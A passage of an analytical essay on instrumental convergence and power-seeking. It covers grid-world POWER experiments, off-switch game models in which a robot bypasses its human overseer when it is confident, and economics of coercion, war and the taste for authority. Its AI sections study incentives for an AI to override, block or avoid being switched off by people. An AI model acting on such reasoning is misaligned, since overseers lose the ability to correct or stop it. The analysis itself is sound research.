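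The switch is that sharp because an optimal adviser changes plan as soon as the alternative is worth slightly more. Real advisers would presumably change more gradually. The model also leaves out a common response to advice, which is to use the information to make a different plan. But Oberman does show that resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, which suggests a remedy.

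### How much of the conflict the set-up creates

Harris and Suo explain in a footnote that they draw a separate random reward for every joint state. When the human steps from one cell to the next, all the AI's rewards change, including those for cells at the far end of the maze. In effect, each agent has final preferences about where the other stands, and the instrumental argument was supposed to work without any final interest in the other agent.

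Suppose instead that each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and that the two agents could pass through each other. Each agent's POWER would then depend only on its own position, so the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's over all joint states would be exactly zero. The negative correlations on the 3×3 grid, and in the maze without the no-overlap rule, therefore come entirely from the way rewards are drawn.

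The corridor result holds up somewhat better, because a body in a doorway does physically block the way. But an AI that cared only about its own cell would have no reason to shut the human in unless the human was likely to get in its way, and staying at the exit to block it would keep the AI from going where it wanted. The value of blocking in Harris and Suo's maze probably comes partly from the AI's preferences about the human's position, though their results don't show how much.

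Some real goals resemble the ones in the maze. A ruler who wants an orderly capital cares where people gather, and a parent cares where a child is at midnight. But a company that wants copper cares where the villagers are only if they own the land, work in the mine or block the road. For goals like this, an incentive to control people must come from what they can provide or prevent. Assigning a random reward to every joint state leaves this out, because it makes the agent care directly about where people are.

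The AI also adapts to the human without the human adapting in return. The human never finds out that the AI is optimising, so it keeps walking into the corridor even when the AI is about to close it. A person who could learn would stay out, or offer the AI something to leave the exit open. Harris and Suo chose this set-up because there is often more than one stable outcome when two agents adapt to each other, and POWER would then have no single value. The set-up is a reasonable model of a dominant AI facing people who cannot keep up, but a poor model of a firm whose customers, rivals and regulators respond to what it does.

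It is also a strong assumption that an agent's goals are independent of people's goals, at least for systems that people design. Thorstad observes that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned on the usual definitions, because it would have an undesirable goal, even though its goals would otherwise match its users' almost perfectly. Faults in training may well be common and still leave a system's goals related to those of its users.

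Harris and Suo say that their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, a handful out of hundreds of experiments, and that they would welcome evidence that misalignment by default is less robust than they think. Their examples are an existence proof that an agent can gain from power over another agent whose goals are unrelated to its own. How often this happens depends on whether the other agent can affect what the first one wants and whether it can respond.

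### People who can overrule an agent

A person who can switch an agent off affects nearly everything it might want, wherever that person is. This could give the agent a reason to want the person out of the way, but Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, found conditions under which an agent would rather leave the person in charge.

In their game, a robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how good the plan is. The human knows how good it is but can't simply write down her preferences for the robot.

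Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Suppose also that she judges wrongly 10% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. This fixed error rate is the way Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model human mistakes. The robot's options are then worth

- acting alone: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- deferring: 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5
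- switching itself off: 0.

The robot does best by deferring to the human. She will sometimes stop a good plan, which lowers the average payoff by 0.6, but she will usually stop a bad one, which raises it by 3.6. The off switch is useful to this robot because her decision to press it carries information that the robot lacks.

Now suppose the robot is certain that the plan is worth +10. Acting alone is worth 10, and deferring to the human is worth only 0.9 × 10 = 9. Her error rate is the same as before, but her power to intervene now lowers the plan's expected value because, as far as the robot can tell, any intervention would be a mistake.

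If the robot thinks the plan is good with probability p, and the human errs with probability e, then acting alone is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e), so deferring is better when p is less than 1 − e. When gains and losses are equal in size, the robot therefore defers as long as it is less confident that the plan is good than that the human will judge correctly. If she errs 10% of the time, the robot defers when its confidence in the plan is below 90%.

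Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a human who never errs. The robot's gain from deferring, over its next best option, is the smaller of two amounts: the probability that the plan is good times its average value when good, and the probability that it is bad times the average harm when bad. Neither can be negative, so deferring is never worse. In the example the amounts are 6 and 4, so a perfect judge would raise the robot's expected score by 4, from 2 to 6. They also prove that a robot certain of the plan's value has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational human.

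An incentive to overrule people isn't always a defect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. Letting the child switch the car off would be reckless, since the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a very poor judge of its driving. Wängberg and colleagues conclude more generally that a robot will not let a human decide if it believes she is too irrational to know what is good for her, even when its only purpose is her good. The incentive is harmful when a robot treats a competent adult like the toddler. If the robot in the example wrongly believed that the plan was certain to succeed, it would act alone and expect 10, but the human would get 2 on average instead of the 5 she would have had if the robot had left the switch to her.

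### Variations on the game

A robot must have some doubt about the plan to defer to an imperfect human, but doubt isn't always enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that doubt is necessary in a version where the human first communicates her preferences and the robot estimates their strength. In the example, a robot that is 95% sure of the plan expects 9 from acting alone and 8.5 from deferring, so it has reason to act alone despite its doubt.

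Designers can't solve this by making robots doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot serves its user best when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra doubt strengthens its incentive to wait for the user's decision but lowers the value it produces, and the loss is steeper when the robot has many possible actions. They acknowledge that in their model, the user's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn this in other ways, her control of the off switch would be less useful to it.

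Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. The four combinations are equally likely. Running old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Running modern code is worth +5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the machine.

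If the assistant always asks, the user should say yes only on version 2.0, and the expected value is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best arrangement therefore has the assistant bypass the user half the time, even though she makes no mistakes and the two want exactly the same thing. If either could tell the other everything it knew, the one with all the information could safely decide alone. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies, such as giving the user more information or letting the two exchange a few messages, sometimes make the assistant defer less.

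These robots all want what is best for the person who can switch them off, but most actors have other goals. An airline benefits from a safety inspector's power to ground its planes when the inspector finds a cracked wing that its own engineers missed, because the airline doesn't want crashes either. It gains nothing from a noise regulator's power to ground planes so that the neighbours can sleep, unless it cares about the neighbours or fears being sued. The airline learns from the regulator's decision what someone else wants, which doesn't help if it is already sure of what it wants itself. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues more generally that people's power to overrule an agent lowers the agent's expected success at almost any goal it treats as settled. Clark argues that this gives the agent an incentive to see that power reduced but doesn't establish that the agent will act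 on it, and that the incentive can reverse if the agent is unsure of its goal.

One can also try to give an agent a goal that is better met when other people have more options. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes an AI system that bases its decisions on a measure of how much power people have, and that would avoid disempowering them "by definition". The approach looked promising to its designers in small grid worlds and worked cases, and they think it might be safer than having a system maximise some external reward. They have not yet tried it in large environments with real people. It would also depend on the system's model of what people can and will do. The designers warn that faulty training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model that overestimates how much power people really have.

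## When does controlling people pay better than trading with them?

In the off-switch games, a robot could bypass its user without losing anything. Firms and rulers usually have to pay guards and track down runaways, and the people they control may work badly or take revenge. Those people would often have done the same work for a wage. An actor who wants people's labour or obedience therefore has to compare the cost of controlling them with the cost of winning their consent.

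### A worked comparison

Suppose a worker's labour is worth 100 a year to an employer, and the worker could earn 60 elsewhere. If the employer trades, the wage must be at least 60, which leaves 40. If the employer uses force, he or she pays no wage, but guards cost 30 and the worker's food and shelter cost 20. Output also falls by 15, because an unwilling worker is slow or careless. That leaves 35, so the employer earns slightly more by trading.

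Now suppose a growing town nearby starts hiring, and the worker's outside option rises to 80. Trade leaves the employer only 20, while coercion still leaves 35. But the town also gives runaways somewhere to go. If guarding the worker now costs 55, coercion leaves 10, and the employer is better off paying the higher wage.

| | Outside option | Guards | Trade leaves | Coercion leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
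| At the start | 60 | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| Better jobs elsewhere, escape no easier | 80 | 30 | 20 | 35 |
| Better jobs elsewhere, escape easier | 80 | 55 | 20 | 10 |
| Hardly any jobs elsewhere | 20 | 30 | 80 | 35 |

Both methods start with labour worth 100, so that value cancels out of the comparison. Coercion pays better when guards, upkeep and lost output together cost less than the wage people would accept. At the start they cost 65 and the wage is 60, so trading pays better.

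The table leaves out retaliation. A 5% chance each year of a revolt that costs the employer 200 would lower the expected return to coercion by another 10. The loss of 15 from resentment is only a guess, and it probably varies a good deal with the kind of work. Experimenters have tried to measure resentment directly.

### Free land and serfdom

Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, used similar reasoning to explain a puzzle in Russian history. Before 1550, peasants were free, but a hundred years later they were serfs. Meanwhile, Russia had conquered the whole length of the Volga and opened up vast areas of good soil, which one might have expected to make peasants freer.

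Domar starts with a country where good land is free and farming takes only labour. A family that can grow 100 sacks of grain on its own plot won't work on someone else's land for less, and a landowner who pays that much has nothing left. Suppose the government then gives all the land to the gentry. The peasants now have to work for a landowner, but they can choose which one, so the landowners bid against each other until most of the harvest goes to wages. Landowners can live off their estates only once the peasants lose the right to move. Domar concludes that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three.

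The Russian state wanted landowners who didn't have to work, so that they could serve as soldiers. It spent 50 of the 103 years up to 1595 at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and it fought the Crimean Tatars continuously. Taxes couldn't support such an army, so the government gave its soldiers estates to live on. But the peasants were leaving for the Volga, and powerful magnates were luring others away with privileges and protection. Under pressure from the soldiers and others, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to leave. In the first half of the nineteenth century, novelists still indicated a landowner's standing by how many "souls" (registered male peasants) he owned, and seldom mentioned how much land he had.

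Many people had assumed that slavery would die out because free workers have more motivation and produce more. Domar replies that an owner who cares about profit will free his slaves only if

P_f − P_s > W_f − W_s,

where P_f and P_s are what a free worker and a slave produce, and W_f and W_s are what each costs, including the extra supervision that slaves need. In the worked example, the free worker produces 15 more and at first costs 10 more (60 against 50), so the owner gains by freeing the slave. When the outside option rises to 80, the free worker costs 30 more and the owner keeps the slave. Economic progress can increase both sides of the inequality, so it doesn't reliably end slavery. Domar notes that the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton, made American slavery much more profitable.

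Overpopulation ends slavery more reliably. If there are so many workers that wages fall to subsistence, a free worker costs hardly more than a slave and is less trouble. Slaves then "become free provided they stay poor", as in the last row of the table.

Domar acknowledges that free land doesn't produce serfdom unless a government stops peasants from leaving. The northern United States, for example, had plenty of land but became a country of family farms. He also acknowledges that his hypothesis doesn't explain why serfdom did not return to England after the Black Death of 1348 made labour scarce. Domar suggests that the plague hit some estates harder than others. Landowners who had lost most of their peasants would have wanted to attract peasants from other estates, so they had no reason to support a ban on movement. If this is right, how hard it is to coerce workers depends partly on whether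 coercers can cooperate, since it is much harder to hold a worker whom the neighbours want to hire.

### Why scarce labour can push either way

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which labour scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. An employer chooses how much to spend on "guns", their term for anything that makes refusal worse for the worker, such as armed guards, friendly courts or the confiscation of identity documents. A worker who refuses gets ū − g, where ū is the outside option and g is the harm the employer can do before the worker gets away. A worker who accepts chooses an effort level a, the probability that a project succeeds. Success produces x units of a good, which the employer sells at price P. The employer can reward success and punish failure, but can't dictate effort.

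Each extra unit of g lets the employer cut the reward for success by one unit. The employer pays this reward only when the project succeeds, so the average saving is a. An extra unit saves 0.5 on average if the worker succeeds half the time, and 0.9 if the worker succeeds nine times in ten. Threats are therefore worth more to an employer who wants people to work hard. The employer keeps adding guns until one more unit costs as much as it saves.

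The employer wants more effort when Px − ū, the value of a success minus the worker's outside option, is larger. The outside option is subtracted because a better one raises the reward the employer must give for each success. A higher price for the product therefore leads to more effort and more coercion, and a better outside option leads to less of both. In the worked example, a better outside option made coercion more attractive until guarding costs rose. The results differ because the example's guards shut the worker in completely, while Acemoglu and Wolitzky's worker can always run away and take some punishment, so even a brutal employer has to compete a little with what the worker could get in town.

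When workers become scarce, they produce less in total, so the price of the product rises, which encourages coercion. Scarcity also raises wages in the towns, which discourages it. The net effect depends on whether scarcity adds more to the value of a worker's output or to what the worker could get by leaving. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this could explain why serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death but grew harsher in eastern Europe when population fell there. Western Europeans were buying a lot of eastern farm produce at the time, and the east had few cities for a serf to run to. Acemoglu and Wolitzky present this explanation as plausible but don't test it with price and wage data.

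An escaped worker may also end up with another coercive employer. If the chance of this is γ, each unit of coercion used by the average employer lowers every worker's outside option by γ/(1 − γ), which is one unit when γ is 0.5 and four when γ is 0.8. So where most employers use force, workers gain little by running away, and each employer has more reason to use force.

In this model, coercion makes people work harder, contrary to the worked example's loss of 15. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that this fits what the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman reported in 1974, that slaves in the American South were highly productive. But coercion always reduces the combined welfare of worker and employer. A threat of size g leaves the worker worse off by g for certain, while it saves the employer only a × g, and the employer must also buy the guns. Coercion can even push effort so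 high that the extra output is worth less than the strain of producing it.

Coercion also affects which skills workers learn. Employers coerce productive workers more, which gives workers a reason not to get better at the job, and even to sabotage the employer's equipment. They benefit more from learning skills they could use elsewhere. This may be why forced labour is common in work that takes hard effort and rare in work that takes care or employer-specific skills. Coercion is more likely to reduce the output of a cabinetmaker than that of someone cutting sugar cane.

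A similar pattern may exist in armed groups. *The economics of child soldiering* (Blattman, 2010) describes a theory, developed by Blattman and Bernd Beber, of why some groups coerce recruits and others reward them. In this theory, able people know they have good alternatives and run away if coerced, so groups can trick or threaten only less able people into fighting.

### Evidence from Bohemia and Britain

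Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, tested Acemoglu and Wolitzky's framework on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Villages with more land per worker had more coercion on balance, as Domar expected, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. The effect was much stronger when they counted animal labour as well as human labour. Because all the villages belonged to one serf society, differences between political systems can't easily explain the result. This also means the study is evidence about how hard lords pressed people who were already serfs, but provides little evidence about why some countries had serfdom at all.

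In industrial Britain, employers hired workers for wages under contracts, but until 1875 the Master and Servant laws made it a crime for a worker to break the contract. An employer could have workers prosecuted for leaving to take a better offer. *Coercive contract enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2013) examines when employers did so.

Prosecutions may themselves affect wages, so comparing years or places with high and low wages isn't enough. Naidu and Yuchtman used changes in industrial product prices that had causes outside the local labour market. When the price of iron rises, ironmasters want more workers and try to hire each other's. If employers use the law to hold on to workers, prosecutions should then rise where iron is made. Prosecutions did rise after such shocks in the textile, iron and coal industries. When Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties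 that had had more prosecutions, and wages began to respond more strongly to the demand for labour. *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"* (Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) reproduced all the regression tables in the article.

So a better outside option led to more coercion here, as in the second row of the table. Public courts did much of the enforcing, which is probably why keeping a worker didn't get much more expensive when other jobs improved. An employer who can pass the cost of enforcement on to taxpayers may choose force even when force costs more in total than a fair wage.

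Naidu and Yuchtman think the law did more than help employers exploit workers. In their account, it let workers accept a wage that was lower on average but didn't collapse in a slump. Employers could afford to offer this only if workers stayed through the booms, and the threat of prosecution made workers' promise to stay believable. On this view, workers gave up their right to leave in exchange for a kind of insurance. Whether it was a good deal depends on how much they valued steady pay, and the rise in wages after abolition suggests that they had been giving up a noticeable amount of pay for it.

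### Buying authority

Most employers today have a lot of control over people without threatening them with prison. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, observed that prices, which economists used to explain how resources are used, don't explain what happens inside a firm, where a worker moves from one department to another because a manager says so. Coase called firms "islands of conscious power in this ocean of unconscious co-operation", a phrase from the economist Dennis Robertson, and asked why firms exist if markets work so well. He answered that using a market has its own costs. Someone has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each task, and it is often cheaper to make one agreement under which a person takes instructions.

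In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) compared two kinds of contract. A sales contract specifies the task in advance, while an employment contract gives the employer authority to choose it later, within limits.

An invented example shows when authority is worth buying. A shop owner will need either deliveries or stocktaking tomorrow, with equal probability. The task she turns out to need is worth 100 to her, and the other is worth 40. To make up for the time and trouble, the worker needs at least 50 for stocktaking and 60 for deliveries. If they agree today on stocktaking, it is worth 70 to her on average, which leaves a gain of 20 for them to share. If the worker instead agrees to do whichever task she picks, she gets 100 and the worker needs 55 on average, so the gain is 45. Both can be better off if she pays a little more for the right to decide. That right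 would be worth nothing if she already knew which task she would need.

The same example shows why authority has limits. Suppose repairing the roof is worth 110 to the owner on any day, but is so dangerous that it costs the worker 200. Once the wage is fixed, the owner would order roof repairs every time. A worker who foresees this will demand at least 200. That is more than the repairs are worth to the owner, so she does better to sign a contract that excludes roof work. Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt describe Simon's theory as a trade-off between flexibility and the risk that the employer misuses authority.

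The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that this authority is an illusion. An employer can fire a worker who disobeys, but a customer can also stop going to a grocer who stocks the wrong brand, and nobody thinks the customer controls the grocer. They are right that the employer's strongest penalty is to stop trading, but the grocer barely notices the loss of one customer, while a worker who loses a job may also lose the family's home. The amount of control an employer gets by paying a wage depends on how much the worker would lose by refusing.

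### Why a bargain usually beats a fight

States can make deals with each other, though they can't buy each other's obedience with an ordinary employment contract. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight, since war destroys lives and wealth that both sides could save by agreeing beforehand to the outcome they expect.

Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100, A has an 80% chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. A can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, and B can expect 20 − 10 = 10. Any division that gives A between 70 and 90 is better than war for both. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer war less than any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range equals the total cost of the war, so such a deal always exists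 if fighting costs anything.

Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might still miss it. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to lie about them. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is equally likely to be 80% or 50%, depending on how strong B is. If A demands 60, B will accept in either case. If A demands 90, a weak B accepts, but a strong B fights, and A then gets 50 − 10 = 40. The larger demand is worth 65 on average, so A makes it, with a 50% chance of war. A strong B can't prove its strength beforehand just by claiming it, because a weak B would make the same claim. Strikes can start in a similar way, when an employer underestimates how long the workers can hold out.

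The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose B would win 80% of the time today, but only 30% of the time in ten years. War now is worth 70 to B and 10 to A. A could offer B a permanent 75, which would leave both better off than fighting. But in ten years war will be worth only 20 to B, and nothing will stop A from demanding far more. If most of the territory's value lies in the future, B may attack now. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to a state that is close to developing superintelligent AI, and argues that there is a significant risk that rivals would strike first.

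Some disputes are over things that people can't easily divide, such as a holy site. Powell (2006) argues that this is another commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. The two sides could avoid fighting by holding a lottery with the same odds as a war, but the loser would have no reason to honour the result.

The inability to commit can also keep people in bondage when both sides could gain from ending it. In the second row of the table, coercion leaves the employer 35 and the worker only the 20 spent on upkeep. If the worker were free and earned a wage of 80, the employer would have 20. The worker would gain 60 from freedom and the employer would lose 15, so any yearly payment between 15 and 60 from worker to employer would make both better off. But a serf has no savings to pay with up front, and once free, he could refuse to pay. If he did save the money, his master could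 take it.

Fearon's argument gives actors a reason to avoid fighting, but not to stop making threats. In his model, the weaker country hands over most of the territory because it would lose a war. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers likewise profit from the harm they could do to a worker who refuses, and no worker refuses. An outside observer might see no violence in either case.

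## Do people seek control because it is useful or because they like having it?

Some rulers keep collecting powers long after they have any obvious use for them, perhaps because they like having power. If many people like power for its own sake, the record of kings and bosses who seized control is weaker evidence for the convergence thesis than it looks, because some of them would have seized it even if it hadn't helped them with anything else. We could also infer less from that record about firms and machines, which may not like power for its own sake.

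*Who wants Power* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) quotes a 1938 passage in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell distinguishes between a politician who enters public life to get certain measures enacted and one who wants personal success and adopts whatever programme seems most likely to bring it. The two may behave alike in office, but only the second has a reason to give something up for power that serves no further purpose. To study this difference, economists have run experiments in which they give people authority, make it costly to keep, and count how many keep it.

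### Keeping authority at a loss

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, ran experiments on this question in Zurich with 504 subjects, mostly students. A boss and a subordinate look at 36 cards on a screen. One card is face up and pays each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one is best for the boss, another is best for the subordinate, and the other 33 pay nothing. Before the search, the boss can hand authority over the choice of card to the subordinate for that round. Each player then decides how hard to search. A search level of 45 gives a 45% chance of learning what every card pays, and the cost rises with the square of the level. After the search, the subordinate recommends a card, but whoever has authority makes the choice.

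In the version of the game where delegating earns the boss the most, she gets 40 points from her own favourite card and 35 from the subordinate's, so she loses little if he chooses. He should also search harder once he has authority (55 instead of 35), which lets her search less (25 instead of 45). If both play as the theory predicts, she can expect 25.6 points from delegating and 23.3 from keeping authority. Yet in the versions where delegating should earn bosses more, they did it only about 40% of the time. They weren't too pessimistic about their subordinates, since in a clear majority of cases their own guesses about how hard the subordinates would search implied that delegating was profitable.

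Fehr and colleagues attribute much of this to a dislike of being overruled. After delegating, a boss sometimes learned where her favourite card was and then saw the subordinate choose his own favourite instead. At other times he made the same choice, but she had learned nothing. His choice paid her the same in both cases, but she was significantly less likely to delegate in the next round if he had overruled her. Bosses also delegated more in a version where they could never learn the cards after delegating, even though delegating was less profitable there. Regret could produce the same pattern, because a boss who sees the subordinate pass over her favourite card knows she could have had it. She would then be keeping authority to avoid a bad feeling, not necessarily because she enjoys having it.

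A boss might also keep authority because she dislikes the risks of delegating. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tried to rule out such explanations. They found the point at which each boss was just willing to delegate. At that point she faced two gambles, one from delegating and one from keeping control. They then had her value both gambles as lotteries, with no authority attached. If she valued the delegation gamble more highly, the difference was what she had been giving up for the right to decide. The large majority of subjects valued that right beyond its practical benefit. This extra value was higher when more money was at stake and when the two players' interests were closer. The second result is hard to explain by usefulness, because authority is less useful when the other player would choose much the same thing.

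### Power, freedom and interference

In both games, the decision affects the boss's own earnings as well as the subordinate's. Bartling and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their subjects liked affecting someone else's pay or disliked having someone else affect their own. Someone who only dislikes interference has no reason to control people who can't interfere.

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, tried to separate the motives. In their terms, people have freedom when their own preferences determine what happens to them, and power when their preferences determine what happens to someone else. They suffer interference when someone else's preferences determine what happens to them. In the experiment, 244 students in Cologne played in pairs. One player bid for the right to choose between two cards, one of which would pay her, say, 75 points and the other 25.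 If she won, she would see which card was better for her before choosing, so she could get 75 points. If she lost, her partner would choose the card that was better for him, which was equally likely to be good or bad for her, so she would get 50 points on average. The right is therefore worth 25 points to someone who doesn't mind risk.

Players bid more than their financial interest justified, even allowing for the caution they showed in separate lottery choices. They overbid by an average of about 20% of the difference between the good and bad payoffs, or 10 points in this example. Neri and Rommeswinkel then varied what the winner got. In half the rounds of the main game, the winner's choice made no difference to her partner's pay, so winning gave her no power, but bids were not significantly different from those in the other rounds. In another version, the winner received the good payoff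 automatically and had nothing to choose, so winning only stopped her partner from choosing for her. Players still overbid by about as much.

Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people value decision rights because they dislike interference. This motive best explained the bids of 56% to 77% of the players they analysed, but the evidence is weaker than that range suggests. The 77% comes from only 22 people, and the 56% comes from versions of the game in which a dislike of interference and a liking for freedom predict the same bids. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) found that subjects in France and Japan instead wanted to rely on themselves, and that independence from others made no significant difference. Neither set of experiments found much desire for power, which best explained the bids of at most 8% of players in Neri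 and Rommeswinkel's main game.

However, the power on offer in Cologne was rather abstract, because a player never learned which card her partner preferred and so couldn't help or hurt him on purpose. Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *Preferences for Power*, offered 288 students at Pennsylvania State University more concrete power over a partner's pay. By default, a player and her partner each received $12.30. She could pay up to $2 for the right to set her partner's pay anywhere from nothing to $16.30. This right gave her no extra money and no protection from anyone.

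She might still pay because she wants her partner to have a particular amount, so a second part checks for this. Suppose she paid $1 in the first part and gave her partner $5. In the second part, she chooses between the same result ($11.30 for her and $5 for her partner) and $12.30 for each of them. If she paid to get that result, she should choose it again. If she switches to the equal split, she was probably paying for the chance to decide.

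Pikulina and Tergiman focused on the 178 subjects whose choices followed a consistent pattern. Of these, 27.5% paid in the first part but never in the second, and they were willing to pay $1.08 on average, almost 9% of what they would otherwise have received. Another 48% paid in neither part. The people who paid only for power gave their partners $9.91 on average, less than the partners would have had if nobody had exercised power over them. They also varied the amounts a good deal from round to round, as if they didn't much care what the partner got.

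This behaviour almost disappeared when the recipient was a charity, although the range of choices was the same. The same happened when paying meant that a computer would set the partner's pay at random. These subjects apparently wanted to choose exactly what another person received. That may explain why Neri and Rommeswinkel found so little desire for power among players who had to exercise it blindly.

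Gomez-Martinez and Herz tested a broader group, with 1,800 online participants in the United States, Mexico, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland and Portugal. They first looked for two ways of dividing money between two strangers that a participant thought equally good, for example 2,000 points each or 3,000 for one and 1,200 for the other. They then asked how much she would pay to choose between the two herself instead of leaving the choice to another participant. She chose in private and gained nothing from either split, so someone who wants power only for its results should pay nothing.

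They found such a pair of splits for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4% paid to choose, 39.8% would not pay either way, and 18.8% paid to avoid choosing. Those who paid to choose gave up 8.2% of their endowment on average, and those who paid to avoid it gave up 4.7%. Across everyone, counting payments to avoid choosing as negative, the average payment for power was 2.5%. A slight remaining preference between the splits could account for some of the smallest payments, but it wouldn't explain why nearly a fifth of people paid to have someone else decide. People who paid more for power also tended to put less weight on equality and to view rule by a strong leader or the army more favourably.

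All of this concerns power over other people's money, whereas *Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence* (Hertz, Tyropoulou and colleagues, 2020) examines influence over their decisions. In four experiments, participants competed with a rival to influence a client, and most gave up some of their earnings to raise the chance that the client would pick them. Some may have cared more about beating the rival than about influencing the client.

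### How people respond to being controlled

In the Zurich game, between 30% and 50% of subordinates, who lacked authority, didn't search at all, depending on the version, although this lost them money. If the boss searched as hard as the theory predicts, a subordinate who chose a search level of 5 would have spent about 0.06 points and earned more than ten times as much on average. Regret may be part of the reason here too, since a subordinate who searches successfully may find that the boss ignores his advice.

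In 2006, the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied a more direct form of control, in which an employer sets a minimum amount of work. Fehr and colleagues cite their study as one of several experiments on the "hidden costs of control", which found that controlling people makes them less willing to return a favour. An employer who sets a minimum gets more from workers who would have done less, but may get less from those who would have done more.

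Suppose that six of ten workers would voluntarily produce 30 units each and the other four would produce nothing, for a total of 180. The employer then imposes a minimum of 10, so the four produce 40 between them. If the other six resent the rule and cut back to 20 each, the total falls to 160. If they cut back only to 25, it rises to 190. The minimum raises output as long as the willing workers cut back by less than about 7 units each. So an experiment can find real resentment even when the rule leaves the employer better off, which is more likely where few workers would do much without it.

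An employer who cares only about output would drop the rule if the total fell to 160, but one who enjoys giving orders might keep it and blame the workers. Resentment therefore weakens the instrumental case for control but may do little to discourage people who want control for its own sake.

### From the laboratory to rulers, firms and machines

These games lasted an hour or two at most and involved strangers and small sums. Subjects in the main Zurich sessions earned about $35, and those at Pennsylvania State about $18. They faced none of the dangers of holding political power. The experiments are good evidence that some people will pay for power over others even when it brings them nothing else. They don't show how much someone would sacrifice to rule a country, and Gomez-Martinez and Herz say that their study can't be used to compare the strength of intrinsic and instrumental motives.

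The people who hold power are also not a random sample. If the 41.4% who paid to choose were three times as likely as everyone else to seek high office, they would make up about two thirds of the candidates. A taste for control could therefore be much more common among rulers, whom history is mostly about, than among experimental subjects. But rulers also have stronger practical reasons to keep power than anyone in a laboratory. For example, a dictator who expects his successor to have him shot has a reason to stay in office even if he doesn't enjoy it.

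Managers may keep decisions to themselves because they like having authority, even when delegating would raise the firm's profits. Fehr and colleagues suggest that this liking may be part of why some managers build empires at their shareholders' expense. So when a firm controls its staff closely, the aim isn't necessarily profit.

Someone who believes in the convergence thesis could reply that people like power because it was useful to their ancestors. Those who gained influence over others may have had more food or more surviving children, and passed on the taste, much as people inherited a liking for sugar. This is plausible, though none of these experiments tests it, and upbringing could also produce such a taste. If it is right, the taste is evidence that power was useful, but only for leaving descendants, in one species that lived in small groups, while the convergence thesis covers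 a wide range of goals and situations. People also go on eating sugar when it harms them, and a taste for power could outlast its usefulness too, so judging by a modern ruler's behaviour would still lead us to overestimate what he gains from control. A machine doesn't inherit the taste in this way, but it might acquire something similar if its training repeatedly rewarded it for gaining power.

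## How much do firms gain from influencing customers and lawmakers?

Companies leave better records of what they spend on influence than rulers or bullying managers do. The research company WARC forecasts that advertisers worldwide will spend $1.34 trillion in 2026, 11.9% more than in 2025, according to Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) puts the total at $1.3 trillion, excluding political advertising in the United States, and advertising's share of GDP at its highest since 1999. The advertising group Dentsu has a lower forecast of $1.16 trillion even in 2027, according to advertising.gr's *Dentsu*. WARC expects Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to take 59.7% of advertising spending outside China in 2026, or $659.6 billion, according to invidis' *Market Research* (2026).

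Lobbying costs far less. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that adds up disclosure reports, counted about $4.4 billion in spending on federal lobbying in the United States in 2024.

These sums show that firms believe influence is profitable, but they could be wrong. To find a firm's incentive, we need its return on investment (ROI), which is the profit from the extra sales minus the cost of the advertising, divided by that cost. An ROI of −100% means that the advertising produced no extra sales, and an ROI of 0% means that the profit from the extra sales just covered the cost of the advertising.

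### Why advertisers rarely know their return

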